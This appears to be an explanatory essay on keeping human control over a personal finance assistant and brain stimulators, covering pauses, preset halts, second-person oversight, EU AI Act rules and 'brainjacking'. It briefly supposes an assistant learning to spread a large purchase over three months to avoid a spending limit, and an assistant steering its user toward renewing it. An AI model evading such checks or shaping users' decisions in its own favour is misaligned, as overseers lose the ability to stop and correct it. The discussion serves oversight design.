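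An advance directive usually takes effect once the person is no longer competent. Martin is still competent in December because he can understand the decision, weigh it and explain it, so the law would normally follow what he wants then, whatever he wrote before. He could try to make his rule irrevocable, but that would bind him to the judgement he made when he knew least about the assistant. As a compromise, he could allow himself to revoke the rule only after a 30-day delay, though the assistant could keep advising him during that time.

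The rule can also fail in more ordinary ways. It covers only what he foresaw, so it does not help if the company starts selling him insurance next summer. Somebody has to work out how the plain savings plan would have done, and if the assistant does this, it is assessing its own work. If the assistant helped to write the rule, the rule does not predate its influence.

Martin might do better to change what happens if he does nothing. He could have the subscription lapse each December unless he writes his own reasons for renewing it. The assistant could still influence those reasons, but the subscription would no longer continue just because he did nothing.

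### Regular periods without the assistant

Before each November break, Martin could write down whether he wants to renew and why, then answer again at the end of the month. If his answers differ, he has learned that his opinion depends on whether he is using the assistant, but he still has to decide which answer is better.

He cannot tell from a month of investment results whether the assistant invests better than he would alone. Suppose the assistant earns him, on average, 0.1 percentage points a month more than he would earn alone, while chance makes the monthly gap vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even if he could run both methods side by side, he would need about 1,600 months, or 133 years, for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. In a month, he can learn simpler things, such as whether he can find all his bills and explain why he owns each investment.

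A break may also mislead him. If he forgets a bill in the first week, the assistant will seem indispensable, although he may have forgotten only because he is out of practice. A month may not be enough to undo ways of thinking he picked up over two years. Patients with implants have a harder problem, since a break can bring back their illness.

### A second person

Elena has not spent two years talking to Martin's assistant, so she may notice things he misses. For a patient with a stimulator, a clinician could play this part. But Elena can fail for several reasons:

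- She may see only the monthly summaries that the assistant writes.
- The company may recognise only the account holder, which would leave her able to persuade Martin but not to stop anything.
- She may expect to inherit his savings and want him to spend as little as possible, or she may use the same assistant herself.
- A bank transfer may go through before she hears of it.

They also need a rule for disagreements. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how controllers ask every station before a rocket launch, and a single "no-go" stops it. Martin and Elena could similarly let either of them pause the assistant but require both to agree before it restarts. This makes unnecessary pauses more likely, which is acceptable if his bank keeps paying the rent and electricity by standing order. It would be a bad rule for a device that someone needs in order to move or speak.

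### A stop that triggers on a measured sign

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues like this arrangement because people choose the amount when they are calm rather than in a panic. A preset halt also acts faster than Elena could.

False alarms are a problem if real trouble is rare. Suppose something goes wrong in 10 months out of 1,000, and the spending limit catches 9 of them. If it also halts payments in 5% of the other 990 months, that makes about 50 false alarms, and only about 15% of the halts respond to real trouble. Martin may soon restart payments without checking. The assistant might also avoid the limit without anyone intending it to. If its training penalises interruptions, it may learn to spread a large purchase over three months.

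The spending limit does nothing about the renewal, because nobody can reliably measure whether someone's judgement has been distorted. If Martin accepts 98% of the assistant's proposals, he may have stopped thinking about them, or the proposals may be very good. A stimulator that acts on brain signals can make a similar mistake, as in the imagined case of the mourner whose device treated her grief as depression.

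Because the four arrangements fail for different reasons, Martin could combine them. A halt could alert Elena, who could look into it while payments are frozen. Martin could then take his November break and decide at the end whether to renew. All of this depends on records that the assistant does not write or select, such as statements directly from the bank.

### Four properties that designers can build in

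The company could also design the assistant to be easier to control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control into four properties of a system of people and AI. They illustrate these properties with automated cars and software that scores job interviews.

The first property is that the AI must stay within an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated system may drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add moral limits, so that the domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can be used as a weapon, but its acceptable use is hammering nails. Martin's assistant can advise on whether to renew it, but its designers could rule that out. This property still applies when user and system are coupled, because an outsider can check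 whether the assistant gave such advice.

Choosing the limits is harder. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes letting AI handle low-risk routine tasks alone and leaving high-risk decisions to people. Judged by cost, a $600 renewal looks routine, but it determines who manages $200,000 in savings. Even if the assistant never mentions the renewal, what it tells Martin about his finances all year will affect his decision.

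The second property is that people and AI have compatible representations of the task, each other's abilities and who is doing what. A car is in danger if its driver believes the software is in control while the software treats the driver as in control. In a coupled system, the representations may match only because Martin has learned to want what the assistant recommends. To check, he needs something from outside the pair, such as a letter about his plans that he wrote to Elena before he had the assistant.

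The third property is that the relevant people have both the ability and the authority to control the system. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. Martin has the authority he needs, but influence and lost practice may have reduced his ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the similar case of a manager who has the final say on whom to hire but only signs off on the AI's recommendations. Kuilman (2025) adds in *AI that Glitters is not Gold* that someone may accept a wrong result because he assumes the assistant knows better. Coupling makes this property more important and harder to verify, and Martin's own opinion of his ability is not enough to verify it.

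The fourth property is an explicit link between what the AI does and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone investigating a result should be able to find the human decisions behind it. A log showing that Martin approved a payment is not enough, because the assistant's advice may have led him to approve it. The log should also include that advice and identify who at the company decided that the assistant could give it. Such a log would contain a lot about Martin's private life, so he has reason to care who keeps it.

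Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, adapt these properties to personal assistants. Their version of the third property requires that the user "or someone else" can observe the assistant's decisions and intervene. Kuilman imagines an assistant that leaves flights out of a user's travel options because other people's preferences outweigh the user's wish to arrive quickly. Because someone other than the user can meet the requirement, such an assistant might be under meaningful human control without being under its user's control.

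### Who holds the switch and who answers for it

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a rule forbidding models to resist shutdown does not settle who uses the switch or who is accountable if nobody does. In their view, people lose control because organisations give it away, one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to say no, and not because AI takes it. These delegations include standing instructions that agents keep carrying out long after the people who gave them have moved on.

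They define an organisation as having control only if somebody in it can notice that something is seriously wrong, object, halt the system and undo its effects, and would face consequences for failing to act. They want every AI developer, funder, regulator and user organisation to answer three questions publicly: who inside can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

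An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. They find the number of decisions that changed after a challenge most informative. The number of stops is less informative, because a good challenge may make a stop unnecessary. They also want organisations to record each consequential decision before acting on it, including who objected and whether the decision can still be undone.

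Most of this would work in a household. Martin could write down that, from 1 January, Elena may pause the assistant, test the pause once while nothing is wrong, and note each time she changes his mind. If she has questioned 12 payments and he has gone ahead with all 12, either his payments were sensible or her objections have no effect.

Holding a named person responsible may make that person too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging people on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not on how things turned out. They also propose protecting junior staff by leaving objectors' names out of the public summary.

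The proposal requires that whoever challenges a decision should not depend on it for pay or promotion, but that person may still depend on the AI for analysis. If an executive asks the company's model whether it should be stopped, the record will name the executive as the decision-maker, though the decision may involve very little independent judgement. To address this, the record could also state what advice each person took from AI, and at least one challenger could work without AI.

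Rosenbacke and colleagues support their approach with 50 older mechanisms, nearly all of which began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is a good reason to start small, though mechanisms that lasted long enough to become examples may not be typical. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication at first. An outside supervisor with the power to stop a system would come later, through contracts and then laws.

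### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act already has a rule about stopping AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The system must then halt "in a safe state".

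No company has to comply with this yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes AI for employment and credit assessment, and the second includes medical devices. The rules for the first group were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements were late.

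Even in 2027, Article 14 will probably not help Martin. Assessing someone's credit is a high-risk use, but managing a customer's own savings does not seem to be one. The Act also requires organisations that use a system to assign people to oversee it, but this duty does not apply to private individuals.

Article 14 addresses over-reliance only by requiring that overseers can remain aware of the tendency. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warnings did not stop people's views from shifting. The article requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. If a patient's implant falls under the Act, Article 14 does not settle whether the device's safe state is switched off, which may leave him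 unable to move, or running at a fixed current.

The ban on manipulation in Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes its aim as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions. According to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban covers a system only if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The law firm Wiggin gives examples from the Commission's guidelines, including hidden images that people do not consciously notice and chatbots that impersonate others.

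The ban can apply even if nobody intended the distortion. But suppose Martin's assistant gives him four true reasons to renew and leaves out the best reason to cancel. A regulator might struggle to show that this was deceptive, or that losing $600 was significant harm. The ban is better suited to a company that deliberately tricks its customers than to an assistant that gradually changes what they find reasonable.

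Chile was the first country to protect the brain in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023 the Supreme Court applied this to Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets that record the brain's electrical activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had bought one and complained about how Emotiv stored and used his brain data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. It also held that using such data for research requires specific consent.

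The ruling gives users a claim over recordings of their brain activity. Emotiv's headset only reads signals, so the court did not have to decide who may adjust or switch off a device that stimulates the brain. Martin's assistant influences him through conversation and records no brain activity, so the ruling would not help him.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, UNESCO asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require explicit consent. It also advises against non-medical use by children, warns employers against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity, and calls for better regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. This last request is closest to Martin's problem, but the recommendation is about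 neurotechnology and does not bind governments, so a user could not enforce it in court.

### When someone else can use the switch

The main objection to sharing control is that whoever can stop a device for good reasons can also stop it for bad ones. Pugh and colleagues discuss "brainjacking", the unauthorised control of another person's brain implant. In 2018 they knew of no such attack on a deep brain stimulator, but attacks on insulin pumps, heart pacemakers and brain-computer interfaces had been documented. Clinicians program a stimulator wirelessly, and a hacker might use the same connection.

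An attacker who knew nothing about the patient could switch the stimulator off or damage brain tissue by overstimulating it. One who knew the patient's condition and where the electrodes were might be able to weaken the patient's impulse control, alter the patient's mood, or reward certain behaviour until the patient learned to repeat it.

Pugh and colleagues imagine three victims. Alex has Parkinson's disease, and a hacker can take away his ability to move by stopping his stimulation. Betty agreed to stimulation for severe anorexia but now wants to stop, and her worried parents consider taking control of her device. Carl's stimulation makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. A hacker turns it on while he is in town, and he harasses someone. Afterwards he wonders whether he can trust that any of his actions are his own.

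Someone can lose freedom even if nobody misuses the switch. In one political tradition, a slave with a kind owner is still unfree, because the owner could interfere at any time. Pugh and colleagues suggest that the mere possibility of hacking could deprive patients of freedom in this sense. Nyholm (2023) points out in *A new control problem?* that more control is not always good, and that control over other people is ethically problematic. If Martin's assistant has become part of his thinking, Elena's power over the assistant is partly power over him.

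The best reply is that consent and limits change the nature of this power. Pugh and colleagues do not count third-party control as brainjacking if the patient has authorised it, and they think authorisation removes much of the concern about autonomy. Betty's parents have no such authorisation, because she agreed to the treatment but not to their control of it. Even an authorised person should have to give reasons, and the authority should expire unless the user renews it. In the political tradition that Pugh and colleagues draw on, power makes people unfree when it is arbitrary, and these limits make Elena's power less arbitrary.

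Even if other people could not use the switch, the user would not have sole control. Martin's provider can suspend his account, and an adaptive stimulator changes its current without the patient's input. Pugh and colleagues question whether letting an algorithm make decisions with the patient's consent always respects his autonomy more than a well-meaning person intervening without his consent.

Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, argues that people using brain-machine interfaces must be able to override them unconditionally, but also asks how far the users' judgement can be trusted. If Martin can always stop the assistant, nobody else can force him to keep it running. But an unconditional right to restart it would let him end Elena's pause early, so he would have to agree beforehand to wait the full 14 days.

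Good security makes the switch less likely to be stolen, and limiting what the switch can do limits what a thief can do with it. If Elena's code can only freeze new transfers for 14 days while the bank keeps paying the bills, someone who steals it can annoy Martin but can't empty his account. Alex needs a different design, because an attacker could harm him just by stopping his device. An emergency command could return his stimulator to a fixed current that his clinician has tested, and only someone physically with him should be able to turn it off completely.
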